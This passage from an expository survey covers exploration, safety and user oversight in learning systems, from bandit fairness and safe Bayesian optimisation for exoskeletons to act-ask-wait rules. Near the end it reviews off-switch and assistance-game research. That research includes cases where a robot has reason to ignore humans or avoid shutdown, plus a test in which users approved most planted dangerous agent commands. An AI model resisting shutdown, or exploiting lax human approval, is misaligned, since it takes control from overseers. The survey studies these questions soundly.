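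In this version, the ratings changed who earned the money but not average earnings. When a sequence's ratings came to favour one quiz, the age group suited to that quiz earned more relative to the other. The tastes of the first few raters influenced which quiz the ratings favoured. Showing each age group only its own ratings raised average earnings, as did replacing the ratings with a personal recommendation based on earlier participants' results. Hiding a quiz's rating until five people had rated it didn't help, because the outcome then depended on which quiz reached five ratings first.

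Participants had very little besides ratings to judge the quizzes by, so ratings probably mattered more than they would in most real markets. Still, the experiment suggests that a system should check whether users want the same thing before it pools their answers.

### The people who come first

The first users of a shared system also bear more of its mistakes, because it has almost no data when they arrive, and later users benefit from their trials. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) point out that average benefit can look high even if doctors test drugs inconsiderately on the first patients, because there are so many later ones.

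They propose Nash regret, which replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean:

Nash regret = μ* − (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T).

Here m₁ is the expected benefit to the first user, m₂ to the second, and so on, and μ* is the expected benefit of the best option. Despite the shared name, this differs from the Nash solution above, which is based on each group's gain over learning alone.

Suppose the first 10 of 100 patients get a treatment that works 20 percent of the time, and the other 90 get the best treatment, which works 80 percent of the time. The ordinary average of their chances of success is 0.74, which is 0.06 below what it would be if everyone got the best treatment. The geometric mean is about 0.70, a shortfall of about 0.10. If even one patient had no chance of success, the geometric mean would be zero.

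The geometric mean belongs to a family of measures called p-mean welfare, which *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) describes as a flexible way to balance efficiency against equity. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and making p very negative counts only the worst-off user. Barman and colleagues thought the geometric mean, which is stricter than the average, needed a special algorithm because standard UCB can perform very badly by that measure, but *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) finds that UCB is nearly sufficient.

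The standard protects early users less than it seems to. Barman and colleagues' first algorithm begins by assigning options at random. By their formula, with two treatments, this stage would cover about 8,200 of 10,000 patients, or about 101,000 of a million. The algorithm can still meet the standard in a long enough trial because a coin flip gives every patient at least half the expected benefit of the best treatment.

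However, each patient receives one treatment or the other, not an expected benefit. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, therefore calculates the geometric mean for each possible complete sequence of treatments, then averages the results. If two patients are each assigned by coin flip to a treatment that works 80 percent of the time or one that works 20 percent of the time, the measure of Barman and colleagues gives 0.5, each patient's expected benefit before the flip. Ghosh's measure gives 0.45, because the geometric mean is only 0.4 when one patient gets the good treatment and the other gets the bad one.

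Ghosh proves that an algorithm can do about as well on this stricter measure, up to slowly growing factors, as long as every option has some benefit. Otherwise, trying a worthless option even once would reduce the score for the whole sequence to zero.

Coming early matters less if people take turns. Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, consider users who return every round, with conditions that stay the same within a round, like traffic on a given morning. In their example, two options each have a value drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The first user gets option 1 and can expect 1/2. If its value turns out to be at least 1/2, the second user gets it too, and otherwise gets option 2. The second user can therefore expect

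1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8.

If the same person goes first for 100 rounds, they can expect to fall 12.5 behind. If the order is random each time, neither person has an advantage on average, and the typical gap after 100 rounds is only about 3. If the system can influence who arrives first, it can keep the expected gap below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. Neither approach helps someone who chooses a treatment only once.

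### Paying or steering users to explore

In the models above, the system mostly decides who tries what. But users often decide for themselves, and each prefers the option that looks best now. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) notes that this preference affects choices about exercise, doctors and hospitals as well as films and restaurants. If everyone waits for someone else to try a new option, nobody may ever learn that it is better.

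One solution is to pay users to try options they would otherwise avoid. *Incentivizing Exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) studies an operator who does this with short-sighted users and has to weigh the payments against the benefits. If option 1 looks worth 0.60 to a user and option 2 looks worth 0.50, a payment of just over 0.10 is enough to get the user to try option 2. The operator then bears the expected cost of the trial.

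Total payments need not be large. A referee's report published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, describes a proof that both regret and total payments can be kept to the order of log T, and that payments can't grow more slowly than that.

But these payments cover only the loss a user should expect given current evidence. Someone who has a terrible result gets the same 0.10 as someone who has a good one. A fixed payment may also attract mainly people who need the money, who would then go through most of the trials.

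The other solution is to control what users know. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, give the example of the navigation app Waze. Its president acknowledged that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about it, so the driver who follows the advice collects that information for everyone else.

An invented example shows why a self-interested user would go along with this. Option 1 is worth some fixed amount between 0 and 1, and option 2 some fixed amount between 0 and 0.8, with all values in each range equally likely. The first user picks option 1, which has the higher average, and only the operator sees the result. A second user who could also see it would try option 2 only if option 1 was worth less than 0.4.

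Suppose the operator instead recommends option 2 whenever option 1 turns out to be worth less than 0.8. A second user who gets this recommendation knows only that option 1 is worth between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average. Option 2 is also worth 0.4 on average, so they have no reason to refuse.

If option 1 is really worth 0.5, the second user loses 0.1 on average by following the recommendation. Option 2 has a 37.5 percent chance of turning out to be better, by 0.15 on average when it is, so each later user can expect to gain about 0.056. The combined expected gain of two later users exceeds the second user's loss.

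Kremer and colleagues prove that when each option has a fixed value, the best scheme of this kind gives the worse option to only a limited number of users, no matter how many come later. They also find that an operator with money to spend should use all of it to persuade the second user.

In *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, Che and Hörner (2015) reach a similar conclusion for new products. Their ideal system recommends a product to some early users more favourably than the evidence justifies. It does this rarely at first, then more often, and stops once the product seems poor enough.

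The operator pays users nothing when it steers them, so the user who explores bears the whole loss. Steering also depends on keeping information from users. In the invented example, a second user who could see that option 1 was worth 0.5 would refuse to try option 2.

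## How can the system's trials be kept within safe limits?

Someone has to go through a system's trials however they are divided among users, so designers often want to rule out the worst trials beforehand. But the system doesn't yet know how a new setting will affect the user. Most of the methods below estimate this from the results of similar settings.

### Judging settings nobody has tried

Several of the exoskeleton methods use a Gaussian process to evaluate untried settings. You can picture its estimates as a curve over the range of settings, with an error band around it. Each trial pulls the curve toward the result and narrows the band, most at the setting the user tried and less at settings farther away. Where nobody has tried anything similar, the curve stays at the prior's value and the band stays wide.

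The designers choose a function that gives the similarity k of any two settings, from 1 for identical settings down to about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the model starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The user then tries one setting and rates it 2, and to keep things simple the rating contains no error. For any other setting, the model now gives

estimate = 2k, standard deviation = √(1 − k²).

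If a setting counts as harmful when its true value is below 0, three untried settings would look like this:

| Similarity to the tried setting | Estimate | Standard deviation | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.44 | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

These chances are reliable only if k is chosen well. If comfort changes more abruptly between settings than the designers assumed, the model will underestimate the uncertainty about settings close to a good one.

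### Starting from a setting known to be safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting while trying only those its model predicts are almost certainly harmless. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced an influential algorithm for this, SafeOpt, and gave patient comfort as one motivating case. SafeOpt needs a threshold h, below which a setting's score counts as unsafe, and at least one setting known to score above it. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to drones, starting from a controller setting that already flies safely.

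The safe set contains the settings that the system has enough evidence to treat as harmless. SafeOpt adds a new setting x′ if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here ℓ(x) is the bottom of the error band at x, d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the fastest rate at which the value can change. In an invented example, a stimulator's user rates comfort from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 4. At the present current level, the bottom of the band is 7, and comfort can't fall by more than 1.5 points per milliampere. Every current within (7 − 4)/1.5 = 2 milliamperes of that level is safe. If trials at the edge of that range show comfort of at least 5.5, the range grows by another milliampere.

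Sui and colleagues also describe a version that accepts a setting if the bottom of its own error band is above the threshold. With a band of two standard deviations, only the first setting in the table would pass, since 1.8 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.92 is above 0 and 1.0 − 2 × 0.87 = −0.74 is not.

From the safe settings that might be the best or whose trial might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt picks the one with the widest error band. In simulations, Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that always picks the safe setting with the highest top of the band. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it never tested mediocre settings at the edge of the set. SafeOpt does test them. Staying above the threshold spares its users the worst trials, but they sometimes get a barely acceptable setting because trying it may enlarge the set to include better ones.

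Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial stays above the threshold and the search eventually comes within ε of the best setting it can safely reach. Their bound on the number of trials needed grows with the number of reachable settings and roughly with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error ε roughly quadruples the bound.

The designers choose δ, which applies to a single run. If a thousand users each go through one run with δ = 0.05, the theorem allows up to 50 of them, on average, to encounter an unsafe setting. The theorem doesn't limit how bad that setting could be.

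Besides simulations, Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recorded muscle responses to 351 spinal stimulations in injured rats. For films, they set the safety threshold at the average rating, and SafeOpt very rarely recommended anything below it. An algorithm with no safety rule recommended a below-threshold film on its fourth try for one user who loved *Return of the Jedi*. On the rat data, the algorithm with no safety rule soon exceeded the safety limit, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable settings. The rat test replayed existing data, so neither algorithm chose what stimulation an animal received.

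### Why the guarantee often fails in practice

The guarantee requires an error band wide enough to contain the true values. Sui and colleagues give a formula for its width, but it is extremely cautious. With a 5 percent chance of failure and measurement noise a tenth as large as the initial uncertainty, the band extends more than 130 standard deviations on either side at the first step. Bands this wide can keep the search from leaving its starting set.

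Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, all previous implementations set the width of the bands by a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as two standard deviations. This makes the search practical but loses the guarantee. In their simulations, the true values sometimes fell well outside such bands, even under fairly easy conditions.

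Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, build a tighter formula into SafeOpt. In the same example, it gives about 3.9 standard deviations after one trial, plus a number that limits how sharply the true values can vary overall (a bound on the RKHS norm). They know of no way to work out that number from ordinary engineering knowledge, and when they set it too low in simulations, the search tried unsafe settings significantly more often. Setting it too high makes the search overcautious. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the number from the data as the search goes on, which requires weaker assumptions, but past trials can't rule out a sudden change in an untested region.

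Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm, LoSBO, therefore uses L and a maximum measurement error to determine which settings are safe, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose among them. Suppose a comfort reading of 7 on the stimulator can't be off by more than 0.5. True comfort is then at least 6.5, so currents within (6.5 − 4)/1.5, or about 1.7 milliamperes, of the tested current are safe. Engineers can often get both limits from physics or a detailed simulation, though Fiedler and colleagues stress that practitioners must check them case by case.

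Even when all the assumptions hold, SafeOpt can find only the settings it can reach by safe steps. Suppose the user is comfortable at 2 milliamperes and even more comfortable at 8, but can't stand 5. Starting from 2, SafeOpt will never get past the settings around 5 to try 8. Like a greedy system that has dropped a good option, it will never collect the data that would show 8 is better.

A small or badly placed starting set makes this more likely. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, faced this problem with mobile-phone antennas, where testing one setting can take a day. Before tuning an antenna's tilt, their algorithm finds another antenna that behaved similarly when engineers adjusted the width of its beam, and copies ten data points about tilt from that antenna into the new model. In one example, this gave the search three separate safe regions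 to start from, so it didn't have to cross the gaps between them.

Data from earlier users would likewise spare a new user some trials, but the safety of the borrowed regions would depend on the users being alike. If a stimulation setting that suited an earlier user would hurt the new one, the model has no data from the new user to predict that. Castell Blasco and Bouton tested their method only in simulation, and note that it helps less when the match is poor.

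### Tolerating some bad trials

Li and colleagues think that such strict methods can be too cautious for exoskeletons. Those methods treat every unsafe trial as a catastrophe, while Li and colleagues consider an occasional bad gait tolerable. Their algorithm, ROIAL, keeps a gait as a candidate if

f̂ + λσ̂ > b₁,

where f̂ is its estimated value, σ̂ is its standard deviation, and b₁ is the boundary between the worst of the four grades and the rest. The designers choose λ. A negative λ requires the estimate to clear the boundary with a margin to spare, as SafeOpt does, while a positive λ lets in a gait that might turn out to be acceptable.

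If the model's uncertainty is accurate, λ fixes the largest chance of a worst-grade gait that the software will accept. That chance is Φ(λ), with Φ the same function as in the formula for comparisons:

| λ | Largest accepted chance of a worst-grade gait | Settings admitted from the table above, if b₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | Similarity 0.9 only |
| −0.45 | 33% | Similarity 0.9 and 0.5 |
| +0.45 | 67% | All three |

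With λ = +0.45, the software can therefore give the wearer a gait that it has no data on. It stops trying gaits in a bad region only after enough trials there or nearby have brought the top of the band below the boundary.

ROIAL chooses among the gaits that pass, picking the one whose rating and comparison should provide the most information. That criterion alone would not rule out painful gaits, and Bıyık, who worked on the algorithm, remarks that a region to avoid is especially relevant when the software chooses its own questions.

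Li and colleagues tested different values of λ on 50 simulated users. The lower the value, the fewer worst-grade settings the software tried. With λ = −0.45, it predicted comparisons among the acceptable settings, where accuracy mattered, about as well as it did with no restriction, and predicted grades slightly better.

In the trial with three non-disabled people, however, the researchers set λ to +0.45. Each person walked in 30 gaits while the software learned, then in 10 more that tested its predictions. The first gait was random because the software had no ratings yet. For each of the other 29 learning gaits, the software drew 500 of the 1,750 gaits at random and applied the rule to those. The four grades were "very bad", "bad", "neutral" and "good", and "bad" meant that the wearer disliked the gait but did not feel unsafe or very uncomfortable.

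The software expected the wearer to dislike at least two of the ten test gaits, but it left out any that it expected them to call "very bad". Most of its predictions were within one grade of the wearer's rating. That is a weak standard for safety, because predicting "bad" for a gait that the wearer finds "very bad" counts as close. Li and colleagues conclude that ROIAL can map preferences while avoiding gaits that feel unsafe or uncomfortable. They don't report how many of the 30 learning gaits each wearer called "very bad", so the experiment is better evidence that ROIAL can map preferences than that it can avoid such gaits.

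### Learning from failures

If some bad trials are unavoidable, the system should learn as much as it can from them. Ordinary comparisons don't record how bad a trial was, since a user who rejects a painful setting gives the same answer as one who slightly prefers the alternative. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, also let the user report a "crash", which can be a real failure or a trial the user strongly disliked.

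When a setting crashes, CrashPBO adds made-up comparisons in which that setting loses to every setting that didn't crash. One crash after ten successful trials adds ten comparisons. These lower the software's estimates for the crashed setting and similar ones, so it becomes less likely to try them. At least one of the first two settings must succeed, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the crash with.

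Menn and colleagues simulated problems in which about half of all settings crashed. When the software compared each new setting with the best one so far, using crash reports reduced crashes from 0.30 to 0.11 per trial and slightly improved the final settings. When it compared each new setting with the previous one, the rate fell only from 0.34 to 0.17. This difference matters for exoskeletons because Tucker and colleagues had wearers compare each gait only with the previous one. Comparing each gait with the best so far would require wearers to remember the best gait or walk in it again.

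The simulations also included SafeOpt with a band of two standard deviations. When its model was exactly right, SafeOpt had few crashes, but the settings it found were no better than those from random search. On standard test problems, where the model was somewhat wrong, SafeOpt crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO, even though CrashPBO has no safety guarantee.

In the hardware tests, three members of the laboratory each tuned a small drone's backflip over 15 trials and had two or three crashes. In another test, which involved swinging a pendulum upright, CrashPBO failed in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for the same method without crash reports. With a small weight attached, the two methods failed 6 and 8 times. These are small samples from single runs, but they show the same trend as the simulations.

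Menn and colleagues define a crash as a failure that may require a reset but leaves the system recoverable. Drone trials that ended in a crash took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 for successful trials. Their approach of learning from failures would suit a stimulation setting that tingles unpleasantly for a moment, but it would not protect a user when the first failure could cause lasting injury.

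### Limiting the total loss

The methods so far judge settings one at a time. Another approach accepts that some trials will go badly and limits how much the user can lose in total. It needs a default, such as the current treatment, whose results are well known. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that after every round t

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

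Here μ(1) is the expected reward of the option used in the first round, μ(2) is that of the option used in the second, and so on. The default's expected reward is μ₀, and α is the share of the default's total reward that the designers are willing to risk.

Suppose the default succeeds 60 percent of the time and α is 0.05. Each use of the default adds 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to the allowance, so after 100 uses the allowance is 3 expected successes. That is enough for five trials of an option that always fails. An option that succeeds 40 percent of the time uses up 0.17 per trial, so the same allowance covers 17 trials. An option that succeeds at least 57 percent of the time uses up none of it.

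Because a new option's success rate is unknown, the Conservative UCB algorithm plans for the lowest plausible rate. In each round, it finds the option that UCB would choose, which is the one whose error band has the highest upper end. It then checks whether the allowance would still be enough if every new option were only as good as the bottom of its band. If so, it tries the option. Otherwise, it uses the default.

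The software learns slowly at first because the bottom of the band is zero for an option with no data. In the example, it has to use the default 19 times before its first trial, and it can then run only one trial in every 20 uses until the bottom of the band rises above zero. With the tighter of the two bands that Wu and colleagues offer, and a 5 percent failure chance, an option that succeeds 80 percent of the time would need about 13 trials to reach that point, or some 260 uses. Someone who uses a device for only 20 rounds would get a single trial, which would reveal little.

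Over a long service life, the limit adds only modestly to the system's regret. Wu and colleagues show that the amount added to the worst-case regret is inversely proportional to α, apart from slowly growing factors, so halving α doubles it. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. Saving up the whole allowance before exploring would be much worse, because it multiplies the regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), or 33 in the example.

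The motivating case is a company that can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue while it experiments with its website. A company can offset a bad day with a good one, but a limit on total losses protects a patient much less. If the 100 uses belong to 100 different patients, the rule would allow 95 of them to have the usual treatment and five to have one that never works. For a single patient, it would permit one disastrous dose after enough ordinary ones, because it counts every failure the same.

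*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires every round to be worth at least (1 − α) times the default. In the example, no user could get an option with less than a 57 percent chance of success. But before using an untested option, the system must learn about it in some other way, such as by trying similar ones.

Both rules apply to expected rewards, which can differ from the rewards users receive. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards received, but it assumes that the default pays the same known amount every time. A default that works 60 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of failing on its first use, and that failure would break the limit before the system had tried anything new. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out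 that even the best possible strategy can fall behind the default through bad luck, so nobody can promise that users will never end up worse off. It also says a system should be especially careful when a choice has lasting effects, because returning to the default may not restore good results. Neither the simple allowance nor the basic bandit model accounts for lasting effects.

### When the safety signal is the user's own report

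With the stimulator, the user's ratings were the system's only measure of how safe a current was. Anyone can see a drone crash, but with a worn or implanted device, the user's word may be the only evidence of discomfort. Relying on it weakens the guarantees in several ways.

SafeOpt's theorem assumes that errors in a user's ratings average out to zero. But someone who doesn't want to seem difficult may rate every setting a point too high. The system will then treat settings with a true comfort of 3 as safe when the threshold is 4, and more ratings will only increase its confidence in the wrong value.

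Random variation in the experience itself is also a problem. The theorem keeps the *average* value of each setting above the threshold and treats variation around that average as measurement noise. Suppose a setting has an average comfort of 5, but the user's comfort varies between uses with a standard deviation of 1. The setting counts as safe under this definition, yet about 16 percent of its uses will feel worse than 4.

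LoSBO's assumptions are no easier to justify here. The physics of a motor may limit how fast its force can change, but nobody can calculate how fast one person's discomfort will rise with the current, and it may rise faster when they are tired. The only certain limit on the error of a 0 to 10 rating is 10 points, and with a limit that wide the safe set could not grow.

Comfort can also be the wrong thing to measure. In the rat data, Sui and colleagues set the threshold on muscle activity. They noted that poor stimulation settings are often painful, but a strong muscle response doesn't prove that a setting is painless. A setting can also injure someone without hurting. The exoskeleton that Li and colleagues used is meant for people with paralysis, many of whom have little feeling in their legs, so they could rate a setting as comfortable while a strap is damaging their skin.

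Designers can guard against such injuries with fixed limits on force, range or dose that apply regardless of what the user reports. Ramella and colleagues did this when they kept the exoskeleton's forces low. A learned safe set can then deal with discomfort inside those limits, where a mistaken or late report does less harm.

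## When should the system act, ask, or fall back on a default?

Even when every setting is safe, the system may not know whether the user wants one of them right now. It can act on its best guess, ask, or do nothing. Horvitz worked out when to do each in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

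### The act, ask or wait rule

Let p be the probability that the user wants an action. Suppose the action is worth 10 if they want it and −40 if they don't, a question costs 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the user always answers correctly and the system acts only after a yes, the expected values are

act: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

ask: 10p − 2

do nothing: 0.

The system should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act without asking when p is above 0.95. If it couldn't ask, it would act whenever p was above 0.8. Asking therefore prevents some unwanted actions when p is between 0.8 and 0.95, and lets the system take some wanted actions it would otherwise skip when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If a question cost more than 8, asking would never be the best choice.

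The threshold for acting depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window is worse for someone concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold, while a missed service is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long message, because users took longer to read it. When LookOut couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. A partial action like this is often a good alternative to a question, since the user can finish the job and has little to undo if the guess was wrong.

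### When the harm is permanent

Asking and acting give the same result if the user wants the action. They differ only if the user doesn't, so with harm H and question cost c, acting is better when

(1 − p) × H < c, or p > 1 − c/H.

The more serious the harm, the closer to certainty the system must be before it acts unasked. If answers are reliable, the threshold for asking stays at 0.2, because the question prevents the harm however large it is. But suppose the user mistakenly approves 5 percent of the actions they don't want:

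| Harm if unwanted | Act without asking above | Ask above, if answers are reliable | Ask above, with 5% mistaken approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.995 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 4,000 | 0.9995 | 0.2 | 0.96 |

For the most serious harm, the system shouldn't even suggest the action unless it is already 96 percent sure the user wants it. A confirmation box is therefore weak protection against permanent injury, and the fixed limits on force or dose are still necessary.

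### Getting more from each answer

The rule so far values an answer only for the present decision. Suppose the same decision will come up five times and the user's wishes won't change. One question then costs 2 and gains 10 on each of five occasions if the answer is yes, so it is worth asking whenever

5 × 10p > 2, or p > 0.04.

With p = 0.1, a system that considered only the present decision would stay silent and so lose 3 on average. This favours asking early, as with Berry's four patients.

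The system can also learn from how long an answer takes. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary, at +a for option A or −a for option B. Let v be the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of A. The evidence at the moment of choice then averages v times the average response time. It also averages a times the difference between the shares of A and B choices. Setting these equal gives

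v/a = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / average response time.

If v is proportional to the difference in value, a user who picks A nearly every time in one second prefers it about four times as strongly as one who also picks it nearly every time but takes four seconds, though their choices alone would look almost identical. Response times could therefore help with the lopsided comparisons that Kayal and colleagues designed their algorithm to avoid.

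But the measured time also includes reading the question and pressing a button. A user with a tremor could look indifferent when they are just slow to press the button, so the system would need to estimate that delay for each person. Quick answers can mislead too, because someone who is tired of questions may say yes without thinking.

### Why an uncertain system should accept correction

Users often correct a system without being asked, by undoing its actions or switching it off. Whether the system has reason to accept the correction depends on how sure it is of the user's goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what earns it. The best strategies can involve the human teaching and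 the robot actively trying to learn.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this to a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human veto it. If the human vetoes exactly the actions they don't want, the robot loses nothing by asking in this way. With the values above and p = 0.9, announcing is worth 9 and acting immediately is worth 5. At p = 0.99 the advantage of announcing shrinks to 0.4, and at p = 1 it disappears.

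Announcing an action first can be worse than simply acting if people make mistakes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, whether or not they want the action. If p is the probability that they want it, announcing is worth 9p − 4(1 − p), and the robot does better by ignoring the human once p exceeds about 0.97. Ignoring the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that the robot can have reason to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation.

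Making the robot less sure of itself would lead it to accept more corrections but also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most valuable to the user when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

A more serious problem is that the robot's model may be wrong in a way that its uncertainty doesn't cover. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead. A robot with this error values the action at 2 or more whatever θ is, so no instruction, including an order to shut down, can change its decision to act. In half of these cases the human loses 50, which reduces the average result by 2.5, while the most the human can gain in any case is 2.

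If engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can get an average of 0.9 instead. But this works only if the robot can't avoid situations where the button is available. An off switch for a worn or implanted device should therefore work independently of the software that learns the user's preferences.

Leaving features the human cares about out of a robot's model has a similar effect. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that such a robot obeys less than it should, while one whose model has irrelevant extra features obeys more.

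The robot can also misread a correction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot stacking blocks. The shape the person wants needs a block at the side next. Another possible shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, so it expects a side block with certainty if they want the first shape and half the time if they want the second. If it starts out 30 percent confident in the first shape, a side block raises this only to

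0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46.

The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely and finishes it. If it starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, nothing the person does can stop it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume people choose their moves partly to communicate. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the second shape would have put a block on top, so the robot can infer from the side block that the person wants the first. They prove that this works for one class of games.

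For a long time, assistance games were too hard to solve except in toy problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. Sixteen participants each built a house alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when building alone. If a participant removed one or two blocks that the assistant had placed wrongly, it often removed the others itself, so the participant had to correct only part of its mistake.

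The assistant's skill depended on its model of people. In simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues got the worst assistants by training them with simulated humans who act almost optimally, and the best by training them with simulated humans who combine planning with imitation of recorded players. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games that approach about 63 percent of what a perfectly coordinated pair would achieve, and proves that guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable.

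### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

A correction comes too late if the first mistake is irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system whose score is its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. Even a 99.9 percent chance of safety per round leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The system never observes these probabilities, but it can ask a mentor to show it what they would do.

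Their first result is that if the share of rounds in which the system asks shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help identify the right action in the next. The system can't ask about every region, so it has to guess in the rest.

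Plaut and colleagues then show that a system can avoid this under further assumptions:

- The mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. (For some families, the situations must also arrive with a certain amount of randomness.)
- What the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.
- The mentor is available whenever the system asks.

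Their algorithm asks occasionally at random, and whenever the current situation is too different from every one in which the mentor demonstrated the action it is about to take. Over time, both its total added risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

This can take a very long time. If n numbers describe a situation, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of rounds in which the system asks a question falls like T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit over a million rounds is 10 percent for n = 1 and 72 percent for n = 10. Someone who uses a device twenty times should expect it to ask nearly every time.

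*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to systems that also have to earn rewards. In the paper's example, a system must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Caution doesn't help it choose, so it needs either prior knowledge or help from someone who knows which action is better.

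A doctor could be the mentor for a system that sets drug doses. Users often can't fill this role themselves. For example, a first-time exoskeleton wearer doesn't know which gaits are safe. Asking a doctor shifts some of the burden of exploration from the patient to the doctor, who has to spend time answering. The guarantee only compares the system with its mentor, so a system that learns from an overcautious doctor can meet it while withholding useful treatment.

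### What happens when AI agents ask

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing software, ask users to clarify tasks and to approve actions. Clarification helps most when the agent doesn't know the goal. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that supplying a missing goal or clarifying an ambiguous one would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points, but that clarification would do little to stop them from violating constraints.

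Agents can learn fairly well when to ask. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 84 percent of the time.

Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask software clients only for information that was relevant and that they could provide. The model matched the 36.8 percent success rate of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. But the clients in this test were simulated, as in *SWE-Clar* (2026), where a language model plays the client. Such tests are better at measuring how much a question helps with the task than how much it burdens a person.

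The evidence on approvals from real people is much less encouraging. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

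The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a stake in the result because it was about to make the automated check the default. Still, if people approve 86 percent of harmful actions, asking them is close to useless. In the example with values of 10 and −40 and a penalty of 2 for asking, asking is never the best option once users approve more than 75 percent of the actions they don't want.

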